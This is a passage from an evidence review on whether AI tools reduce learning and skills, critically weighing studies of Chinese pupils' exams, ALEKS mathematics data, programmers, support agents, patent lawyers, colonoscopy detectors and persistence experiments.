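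The biggest gap in the evidence on foreign languages concerns translation software. The results from Nigeria are of little help here, because a chatbot tutor gives learners more chances to practise, while instant translation lets them avoid practising. A useful trial would let some students translate freely during a language course and restrict translation for others, then compare their unaided writing and conversation several months after the course. To measure the effect on fluency, researchers would have to follow the students for years, including those who gave up.

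## School records and learning-platform data

To study years of ordinary use, researchers have to rely on records that schools and software companies already keep. The students in these records choose their own tools and stop working when they like, but without random assignment it is harder to identify AI as the cause of any change. Two such studies from 2026, one of Chinese secondary schools and one of an American mathematics platform, found that students spent less time on work they could hand to AI and scored lower when tested without it.

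### Thirty months of exams in one Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues obtained records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 from the education bureau of a county in central China. The pupils attended nine schools and made up about 90% of the county's secondary enrolment. They sat closed-book exams in seven or nine subjects every month. For 18,345 pupils, the records also cover weekly homework, which they downloaded and submitted on a digital platform. The platform logged the download and submission times, and the researchers took the interval between them as the time spent on the assignment.

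The bureau surveyed the pupils in late June 2025 and asked when they had first used generative AI. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in their apps before answering. Use was close to zero in 2022 and low throughout 2023, then jumped in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. By the time of the survey, about 80% of pupils had started using it.

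### Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* takes the change in scores among pupils who started using AI and subtracts the change over the same months among pupils who didn't. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because pupils chose whether to use AI. Comparing users' scores before and after they started avoids that problem, and subtracting the non-users' change accounts for other causes, such as a harder exam or the end of the school year. In this invented example, 100 is the average score of pupils without AI.

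| | Before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who start using AI | 101 | 83 | −18 |
| Pupils who never use it | 100 | 102 | +2 |

The estimated effect is −18 − 2 = −20 points. Using only the users' own change would have given an estimate of −18, and using only the gap between the groups at the end would have given −19.

The answer is right only if the users' scores would also have risen by 2 points without AI. Researchers call this assumption *parallel trends*. They can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the groups' scores moved together before anyone started using AI.

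Pupils in the county started using AI in different months, a pattern economists call staggered adoption. Strömberg and colleagues compared the pupils from each starting month separately with pupils who had not used AI by June 2025, then averaged the results by the number of months since the start. They did not use earlier starters as a comparison group because those pupils' own scores might still be falling.

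### Better homework, worse exams

| Outcome | 6 to 10 months after starting | Average over all months since starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% (1.9 SD) | +11% |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Monthly exam score | −20% (1.4 SD) | −13% |

The percentages are shares of the average score among pupils without AI. All three effects grew for about six months and then levelled off. By then, users were spending 45 minutes on an assignment, while non-users still spent 64.

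A fall of 1.4 SD would take a pupil from the middle of the group to below about 92% of it. The figure is so large partly because it is based on an average of seven or nine subjects, which evens out each pupil's good and bad results and narrows the spread between pupils. In mathematics alone, the fall was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still very large.

The county's pupils also take two entrance exams, one for high school at the end of grade 9 and one for college at the end of grade 12. Experts from outside the schools set and grade both. Among pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier, scores were 24% lower on the high-school exam (1.5 SD) and 18% lower on the college exam (1.3 SD). Across all pupils who had started using AI, the average drop was only 7% on each exam. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the exams covering several years of material, most of which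 a pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned without it.

The larger figures describe only the few pupils who had started using AI by June 2023, though *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) presents them as the fall in overall student performance by June 2025. Since 78% of those who sat the exams had used AI, an average loss of 7% among users lowers the overall average by between 5% and 6%. For the monthly exams, Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average across all pupils in the county by 9.9% in June 2025, but by only 3.4% over the two school years before that. They suggest that schools did not react partly because of this slow start, and partly because each teacher sees only one subject, where a pupil's marks often drop sharply for ordinary reasons.

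The losses averaged 27% in the social sciences (mainly politics and geography), 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Younger pupils lost more than older ones (24% against 17%), and the third of pupils with the best earlier scores lost more than the weakest third (24% against 16%). Boys lost slightly more than girls, mostly because they reported more hours of use. Pupils who said they used AI for an hour a week or less lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

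### Pupils who seem to have handed over their homework

Pupils without AI almost always took at least 50 minutes over an assignment, so Strömberg and colleagues treat AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework to AI. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes, including 50% who took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing.

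Nobody saw what these pupils typed, so the label is an inference. A pupil who got a clear explanation and then worked faster would be in the same group. But the group's results look like copying, because their homework scores were about what Chinese chatbots achieve on similar questions and their exam scores were very low. Among users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest homework scores had the lowest exam scores, so a parent who checked only homework would have been misled about how much these pupils were learning.

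The remaining users spent between 50 and 65 minutes on an assignment. They got better homework scores than non-users who took equally long, and about the same exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI did not make these pupils' study time less productive. They doubt that unusual motivation explains the result, because pupils who outsourced and those who did not had similar exam scores before they used AI. Similar exam scores are weak evidence of similar motivation, since pupils with the same marks can differ in how much they want to learn.

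Total homework time also fell, which suggests delegation, because tutoring raises total effort in the model of the student and her essay. Hardly any students who had used AI for more than five months spent over 65 minutes on an assignment, although many non-users did.

The penalty shrank over time. Five months after pupils started using AI, their exam scores were down by about 25% in early 2023 but by 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found that the penalty shrank by roughly the same amount when they followed a single group of early users, so a change in the kind of pupil who used AI does not explain the decline. Pupils or teachers may have adapted, or pupils may have learned more from the explanations that better chatbots gave.

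### Did AI cause the fall?

Users' scores did not start to drop before they adopted AI. In the ten months beforehand, the average scores of future users and never-users stayed within about 0.2% of each other. This suggests that pupils did not commonly turn to AI because their scores were already falling.

A sudden shock could still push a pupil towards AI and lower her marks in the same month. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example in *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* of parents who leave to work in another part of China. He thinks such shocks probably played a minor role, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fall by 20% in six months without AI, and they found only five non-users whose scores fell that far. It also seems unlikely that such shocks hit most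 of the 80% of pupils who adopted AI.

A first smartphone is a more plausible alternative explanation, because a pupil who gets one can install a chatbot, games and video apps on the same day. Games would not raise her homework scores, so AI must have done at least some of her work. But games could explain part of the fall in exam scores, and the analysis cannot separate their effect from that of AI.

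The starting dates are a bigger weakness. In June 2025, pupils had to recall the month they started, which could be nearly three years earlier, and the researchers could not tell whether they had really looked up their registration dates. If many pupils had named too late a month, scores would have started falling before the reported start. Strömberg and colleagues found no such fall and take this as evidence that such errors were rare.

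Some of the earliest reported start dates are hard to believe. The early users whom the researchers followed over time said they had started in October 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and was blocked in mainland China, and Doubao, one of the county's most popular chatbots, appeared in August 2023. Yet these pupils' scores had fallen by about a quarter by early 2023. Less capable text generators existed, but they could hardly have done most of a pupil's homework. Either these pupils meant some other software, or something else lowered their scores. This casts doubt on the largest estimates from 2023 and on the decline from 25% to 16%. It also weakens the evidence for two-year effects on entrance exams, which depends on pupils who said they had started by June 2023.

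The 16% figure for June 2025 is probably the most trustworthy, because it comes from pupils who had started that January, when capable chatbots were available, and who had to remember back only five months. It is still equivalent to about 1.1 SD.

The never-users are another possible source of error. By mid-2025 they were about one in five students, and they may have had stricter parents or no phone. Their exam scores in September 2022 were nearly equal to those of the users, and the two groups differed little in sex, home and parents' jobs. Some of the background data seem unreliable, though. About half the families are recorded as having a monthly income below 500 yuan (around $70), in a county where GDP per person is nearly $6,000 a year.

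As a check, Strömberg and colleagues added pupils who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group. The estimates for all three outcomes were identical to two decimal places. Changing the comparison group would normally shift them a little, so the check may not have worked as intended.

Other checks are more convincing. The fall was similar (23%) on county-wide exams, where all schools set the same questions, which suggests that it didn't come from teachers making their own exams easier or harder as AI spread. Students who never used AI did no worse in classes with many AI users than in classes with few, so there was no sign that AI users harmed their classmates' results.

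Reported use by subject fits less well. About 66% of pupils used AI for mathematics and 55% for English, but only 30% to 40% for any other subject. Yet marks fell more in politics and geography than in mathematics. If the losses in politics came only from pupils who used AI for politics, those pupils would have had to lose about half their marks. Perhaps pupils under-reported their use, or those who stopped doing homework in one subject also stopped paying attention in others. There may also have been a cause that affected all of a pupil's schoolwork at once.

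Strömberg and colleagues point out that the 22% loss in mathematics in China is similar to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues. In standard deviations, however, the loss in China was more than four times as large (0.84 against 0.19). The percentages are closer because average scores in Turkey were low and widely spread. Some of the difference could come from students in China using AI for months, compared with four sessions in Turkey, but no randomised trial has lasted long enough to confirm that losses build up with longer use.

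The evidence that AI lowered exam scores in the county is much stronger than the evidence that it lowered them by 20%. The best evidence that AI lowered scores is that homework got better and shorter while exam results got worse, all starting in the same month. Few other causes would produce all three changes.

### Problems that are easy or hard to hand to a chatbot

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses learning-platform data rather than students' self-reports. The data come from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The main dataset covers 3.2 million attempts to learn a topic, from grade 5 to college algebra, between summer 2015 and summer 2025. ALEKS did not add its own AI help during this period.

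The researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which was much harder to delegate to a chatbot. If students had simply become faster or more careless, they should have sped up on both types. The calculation is again a difference-in-differences, but it compares problem types instead of groups of pupils.

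After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less and less time on word problems, while their time on graph problems stayed stable. The table gives the estimated change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters.

| Students | Change in time on word problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
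| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The age pattern is what we would expect if AI were responsible, because older students do more of their work unsupervised. The estimates assume that the gap widened by a steady percentage every quarter, so they represent its size in 2025. Assuming a single drop at ChatGPT's release instead gives a gap of 14% for high school and 10% for college, which is closer to an average over the whole period.

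Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students were gradually becoming slower at word problems relative to graph problems. Because this drift ran opposite to the later fall, adjusting for it makes the fall larger, at about 37% for high school and 36% for college. Rismanchian and colleagues keep the smaller figures as their main result, partly because the earlier drift may not have continued.

### What changed under supervision

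Students might also have become faster at word problems for reasons unrelated to outside help. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times on 70 questions from an ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take the test at home and others take it under supervision.

Over the eleven quarters, the time students spent on word problems at home fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Under supervision, this relative time did not change (95% interval −3.0% to +3.1%). A general improvement in speed should have appeared in both settings, so the difference is strong evidence that students were getting outside help when unsupervised. AI is the obvious candidate given the timing.

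To test whether students also learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at the placement test that students usually retake after practising on the platform. They used only one of the 30 questions in each retake, the one that the software chose at random. The software picks most of the others to suit the student's level, which would distort comparisons between years. When students were supervised, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems after eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, a 25% fall takes the odds from 1.5 to 1.125, which means that about 53% answer correctly.

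In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem rose by 85%. An increase of that size would raise the share of correct answers from 60% to about 74%. A college that looked only at these tests would have thought its new students were getting better at word problems.

The estimate of lost knowledge is much less certain than the estimates of time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions over more than five years, or about five answers per question per quarter. The 95% interval runs from a 44% to a 2% fall in the odds. The researchers also tested how often chance alone would produce so large an effect by randomly shuffling the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" a thousand times. An effect that large appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty.

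Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain why results fell under supervision and rose without it, but the two changes could have separate causes. Students who use a chatbot during a test at home will score better whatever they have learned, so the rise at home shows cheating and is little evidence of what they know. The fall under supervision could be due to something else, such as school closures during the pandemic, if they harmed the reading that word problems require more than they harmed work with graphs. The data on correct answers begin only in summer 2020, which leaves little time before ChatGPT to detect an existing decline.

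The study also cannot link a student's habits to her later result, because the figures on study time come from courses and those on knowledge come from placement tests taken by different students. Nobody recorded AI use directly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there.

Future data may be harder to interpret. Graph problems were a useful comparison because they were hard to give to AI, but that is becoming easier now that AI systems can read images and operate a web browser. If students use AI for both kinds of problem, the gap between them will shrink even if AI use keeps growing.

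### Time spent and learning per minute

Several experiments found that students learned more with AI, while the school and platform records suggest that they learned less. The findings are compatible if one writes learning as a product:

learning = time × learning per minute

At Middlebury, both groups worked equally long, so AI increased learning per minute. In the Chinese county, pupils chose how long to work, and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. To learn as much as before, they would have needed to learn 42% more per minute (64 ÷ 45 = 1.42). For word problems on ALEKS, the same calculation gives a required increase of about 46% in high school and about 37% in college.

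Such a rise is possible. In the Harvard physics trial, the typical student learned about 2.4 times as much per minute from the AI tutor as in class. But that tutor taught new material one step at a time. Students who paste in a question and copy the answer save time without getting that step-by-step teaching.

The formula also shows that shorter homework cannot explain the whole loss in China. Pupils there spent about 35 hours a week in class and 7 to 9 hours on their main homework assignments. Strömberg and colleagues calculate that the time saved on homework was only 5% or 6% of total study time, while exam scores fell by 20%.

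A rough calculation shows what would be needed to close that gap. Suppose exam scores are proportional to what pupils learn, and pupils do 8 hours of homework a week. If AI users lost only what they would have learned in the 30% of homework time they saved, an hour of homework would have to teach about nine times as much as an hour in class to produce a 20% loss, which isn't plausible. If they learned nothing from any of their homework, it would need to teach only slightly more per hour than class does. So if the 20% estimate is even roughly right, learning per minute must have fallen sharply for many pupils, even though the platform still recorded 45 minutes of work.

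Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils who skip practice learn less from the next lesson, and that those who outsource weekend homework probably also outsource smaller tasks during the week. Both would add to the loss without showing up in the recorded time.

Some readers drew a more hopeful conclusion from the Chinese study. According to Riley's earlier essay *the 50 percent problem*, the Google researcher Blake Richards argued that AI users do as well as non-users, or better, if one controls for how long they study. Riley objected that controlling for study time removes the main way AI did harm, which was by making it easy to stop studying. He also asked Strömberg about a group of users who seemed to do especially well after spending 75 minutes or more on an assignment. The group consisted of 20 pupils, each in a single month.

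Richards's comparison is still useful for a pupil who can make herself put in the time, because it suggests that having AI need not reduce her learning. For a school deciding whether to give everyone free access, the total effect matters, including the effect of pupils spending less time studying. Users who studied for 50 to 65 minutes also didn't get the extra exam marks that Richards hoped for. They learned about as much per minute as non-users did, whereas the typical user would have needed a 42% rise in learning per minute.

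## Evidence from workplaces

Unlike pupils doing homework, employees mostly learn as a by-product of their work. Many studies have found that AI raises workers' output while they have it, but far fewer have tested workers afterwards without it. Contractor and Reyes describe the results of those few as mixed. Most of the research on generative AI concerns learning new skills, and the main evidence on keeping existing skills still comes from studies of colonoscopy.

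### Learning a new programming library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week. Nearly all had four or more years of coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution on request.

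Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding bugs and the ideas behind Trio. Programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on average, and the others about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 SD (p = 0.01). With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

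The largest gap was on questions about finding bugs. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing them taught people the library. This fits the research on desirable difficulties, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

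### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
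| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the other rows about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The study did not randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant, so these averages can't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations. Those who asked only about concepts may have been better programmers, and those who had it fix their code repeatedly may already have been struggling. The 86% is also an average of only two people.

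People who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than people who pasted it.

The biggest limitation is that participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. A programmer who needs Trio for her job will use it for weeks and may later learn what she missed in the first hour. Participants also had little reason to learn, since they received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could. The result may therefore not apply to someone who expects to need the library again, although plenty of real work is done in a hurry too. The quiz didn't ask anyone to write code, so it didn't measure who was better able to build something with Trio.

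The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study is also out of date. Many programmers now use agents that write and test whole programs. Shen and Tamkin expect these to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the user, which is plausible, but the study did not test this.

The researchers checked who had used AI, which is a strength of the study. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platform and verified compliance from screen recordings. The AI users seem to have noticed that they were learning less. They rated their own learning lower than the group without AI rated theirs, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

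### Customer support when the AI fails

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion after studying 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large software company. The agents' AI tool, built on GPT-3, monitored their chats and suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and those with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have the tool. However, both results measure performance with the tool, so new agents could have been copying its suggestions without learning anything.

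The tool sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, and each outage showed how agents performed without it. Agents who had been using AI finished chats 15% to 25% faster during outages than they had before they got the tool. The gain was small if the outage came a month after they started using AI, and larger after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start got faster, while those who had often ignored them did not. We would expect this pattern if agents were learning from the suggestions.

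Outages were rare, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the estimates are noisy and that customers may have brought different problems during outages. The outage figure is probably too high. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before when the tool was working, and if suggestions save any time, agents should be fastest when they have them. For chats during outages, the researchers could measure length but not whether agents solved the customer's problem. Agents also chose how closely to follow the AI, so those who followed it closely may have been quicker learners anyway.

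The outages are better evidence against dependence. Chats during outages weren't longer than chats before agents had the tool. If agents had become unable to manage without AI, the outage chats should have been longer.

### Senior and junior patent lawyers

*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a three-month trial that David Autor of MIT and six Google researchers ran with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Under the plan in the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), a computer would randomly assign lawyers either to work as usual or to receive a specialised AI tool, with training in using it well, for both their daily work and the test tasks. Attorneys who did not know which lawyers had AI scored the work. Drafts by lawyers with AI were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better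 after 90 days.

At 90 days, the lawyers also reviewed and corrected draft patents without AI. Those who had been using it did 0.32 SD better overall, according to a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). A Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that senior lawyers gained 0.45 SD, while juniors, who had less than seven years' experience, gained nothing on average. AI had nevertheless improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors'. The juniors' scores also became more spread out, with more very good and more very poor results.

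Autor concluded that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). If the result for juniors is right, it supports the models of apprenticeship in which AI mainly benefits people who already know enough to check its work.

The result for juniors is very uncertain, though. Only 24 took the unassisted test, and 7 of those had worked without AI, so the margin of error is about ±0.9 SD. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors or lost a good deal. Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not complete the trial, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

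The choice of test may have favoured the lawyers who had worked with AI. Someone who drafts patents with AI spends much of her time checking and correcting text, which is what the unassisted test required. She could get better at editing and still lose some of her ability to write a patent from scratch.

### A business problem in Argentina

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss. To answer it, they had to work out from several documents what had gone wrong in a business and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant running GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD among people with little or no education beyond secondary school and by 0.83 SD among the more educated, closing three-quarters of the gap between them.

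Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI. Less-educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher than similar people who had not. Among more-educated people, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. So AI did no detectable harm to either group, but very little of the improvement remained once people stopped using it.

The questions were about the case participants had just worked on, such as the root cause of the problem. People who had used AI may simply have understood that case better. The researchers would have needed to test them on a new case to show that they had become better at solving business problems.

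The same doubt applies to an experiment in the University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Law students who used AI to summarise legal materials later wrote a better legal analysis without it. The researchers suggest that AI gave them a stronger foundation for the later work, but a good summary could do that without improving their reasoning.

In another experiment, which Shen and Tamkin mention, Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants with no technical background. The consultants could do data-science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it, so Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an exoskeleton.

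### Doctors and the polyp detector

The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps, or growths, in the bowel camera's video as the doctor looks for them. This software is an image detector rather than generative AI.

After the software was introduced, the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found an adenoma (a type of polyp) in 22.4% of these, down from 28.4% before its introduction. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the comparison covered 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they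 measured.

This before-and-after comparison had no group of doctors who never got the software, so other factors could explain the drop in detection. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and detection may vary with the season or may already have been falling.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have grown used to seeing a box around each polyp and so search less actively without it. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less when they used such a detector. A missed adenoma harms the patient either way, but a habit of searching less actively should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

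### Later studies of the same skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the detector, while they used it, and after it was taken away completely. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

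| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after it was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI, after adjusting for differences between doctors (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). In the unadjusted figures, they appeared to keep over half of the gain, but three doctors with below-average detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors' detection rates did not change clearly in any phase.

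Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the detector caused neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean that their detection rate fell from 28.3% to about 23%, so a serious loss remains possible. The odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, just below that interval, although the two studies counted different growths.

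Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without the detector, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the detector. A temporary effect would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had picked up a habit of relying on it. But that would be of little help to hospitals, because they usually introduce such tools to keep using them.

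The lack of change among the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial could also mean that the AI detector slowed their learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and people who are still learning might be expected to improve in that time without AI. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used the detector, so it can't show whether these doctors would have improved without it.

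Two other studies found no sign of harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors for three years after a detector was introduced. The doctors' detection rates without it held steady, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. Three years of practice could explain part of these results. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with a detector later did better on quality measures. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain this.

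The Polish finding is a reason to keep testing how well doctors perform without AI, but later studies have not confirmed it. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, because a polyp detector only helps doctors spot polyps and they still do the rest of the examination, whereas a chatbot can write an entire report.

The closest evidence on generative AI and existing skills comes from the senior patent lawyers. After three months, those who had worked with AI were better at correcting drafts than those who had worked without it. Less encouragingly, the best support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data followed the AI's suggestions more over time, even though access to the tool slightly lowered the quality of their chats. They may have been choosing the easier option. Because their quality fell while they had AI, this is evidence of reliance, not of lost ability.

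### Seniority, feedback or the type of task?

The results look contradictory when set side by side.

| Who used AI | For how long | What they did without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Up to 35 minutes | A quiz straight afterwards | 0.74 SD worse than those without AI |
| Support agents | Months | Chats during outages | 15% to 25% faster than before AI |
| Patent lawyers | 3 months | Correcting draft patents | Seniors 0.45 SD better, juniors no average gain |
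| Argentine adults | About 20 minutes | Questions on the same case | Less educated 0.17 SD better, others no clear change |
| Polish doctors | 3 months | Colonoscopies between assisted ones | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors | Usually about 100 colonoscopies or more | Colonoscopies after removal | No clear change |

Seniority, the popular explanation, fits most of these studies poorly. The idea is that experienced people can judge what AI gives them and learn from it. The patent trial supports this, but weakly because it tested so few juniors. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they were all experienced. Among the programmers, those without AI scored higher at every level of experience. In Argentina, the less educated were the ones who kept some of their gain.

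Cruces and colleagues cite one more result that seems to favour seniority. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the productivity gap between more and less experienced programmers widened when Italy banned ChatGPT. But the gap could have widened simply because the less experienced programmers lost more help, even if their own skills had not changed.

Feedback explains more of the pattern. The programmers would normally have learned from error messages, but the assistant removed most of them. Before AI, the support agents got little useful feedback because their managers reviewed only a few chats a week and often just told them to be quicker. The tool suggested specific wording, and the customer's reply soon showed whether it had worked. The same explanation might apply to the polyp detector. It marks a polyp while the doctor is still searching, so she doesn't find out whether she would have spotted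 it herself. A detector that waited until she had moved on would show her what she had missed.

The type of task matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of feedback. Agents can learn what to write next time from a good reply to an angry customer, much as people can learn from a good cover letter, but programmers probably learn less from an example of working code. The type of test may matter just as much. The Argentine adults answered questions about a case they already knew, while the programmers had to show that they understood a library in general, which is harder after copying an answer.

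There are so few studies, and they differ in so many of these ways at once, that we can't be confident about any of the explanations. But feedback is the easiest factor for an employer to change. A software company could randomly give some of its programmers an assistant that points out errors and others an assistant that fixes them, then ask everyone to debug an unfamiliar program alone. If both juniors and seniors learned more from the assistant that points out errors, the company would have a reason to change its tools instead of keeping AI away from its juniors.

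## Behavioural evidence on persistence and the choice to learn

AI could harm learning by making people less persistent, as well as by taking away practice. An assistant that points out errors and leaves people to fix them will teach them little if they no longer bother to try. AI could also lead people not to start learning a skill. Spending less time on homework is ambiguous evidence of lower persistence, because pupils with AI may need less time. Researchers have therefore looked at whether people give up on problems and whether they sign up for courses.

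### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 increasingly hard fraction problems, from 5/6 − 1/3 to problems with three steps. A randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 chatbot beside the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Everyone did the last three problems alone.

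People could skip a problem by clicking a button. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so people lost nothing by trying. Liu and colleagues therefore measure persistence by the *skip rate*, the share of problems people skipped. On the last three problems, people who had lost the chatbot solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

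The true gaps are probably smaller than these. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the analysis kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the other group, so it compared nearly everyone in the first with the more able people in the second.

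The second experiment fixed this flaw by testing 667 people on three easy problems before any of them had AI and excluding those who solved none. The exclusions removed about the same share of each group, and the gaps shrank.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
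| Second fractions experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the second experiment, people who had used AI still solved fewer problems (a gap of 0.20 SD, p = 0.019), but chance could easily explain the difference in skipping (p = 0.24).

The third experiment used reading questions like those in the SAT, a US college admissions test. People answered five with or without the chatbot and then three alone. Liu and colleagues also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. The difference in skipping was clearer here (p = 0.008) but came from few people, since the AI group's 8% skip rate amounts to about 20 skipped questions among 85 participants. When the researchers removed that group's two lowest scorers as a check, the rate fell to 6%.

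Averaging the second and third experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an increase in skipping of about 0.17 SD (95% interval 0.03 to 0.32), so the chatbot probably made people a little more likely to skip. The evidence that people solved fewer problems is firmer than the evidence that they lost motivation, although the headline of Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* was about AI eroding motivation.

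Skipping also explains only part of the lower scores, because people who had used AI made more mistakes on the problems they attempted. In the second experiment, they got about 79% of attempted problems right, compared with about 83% for the others. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83% and 90%. People also have more reason to skip problems they find harder, so the skip rate partly reflects skill. A cleaner measure of persistence would be how long people keep trying at a task that neither group has practised, such as a word puzzle after a session of fractions.

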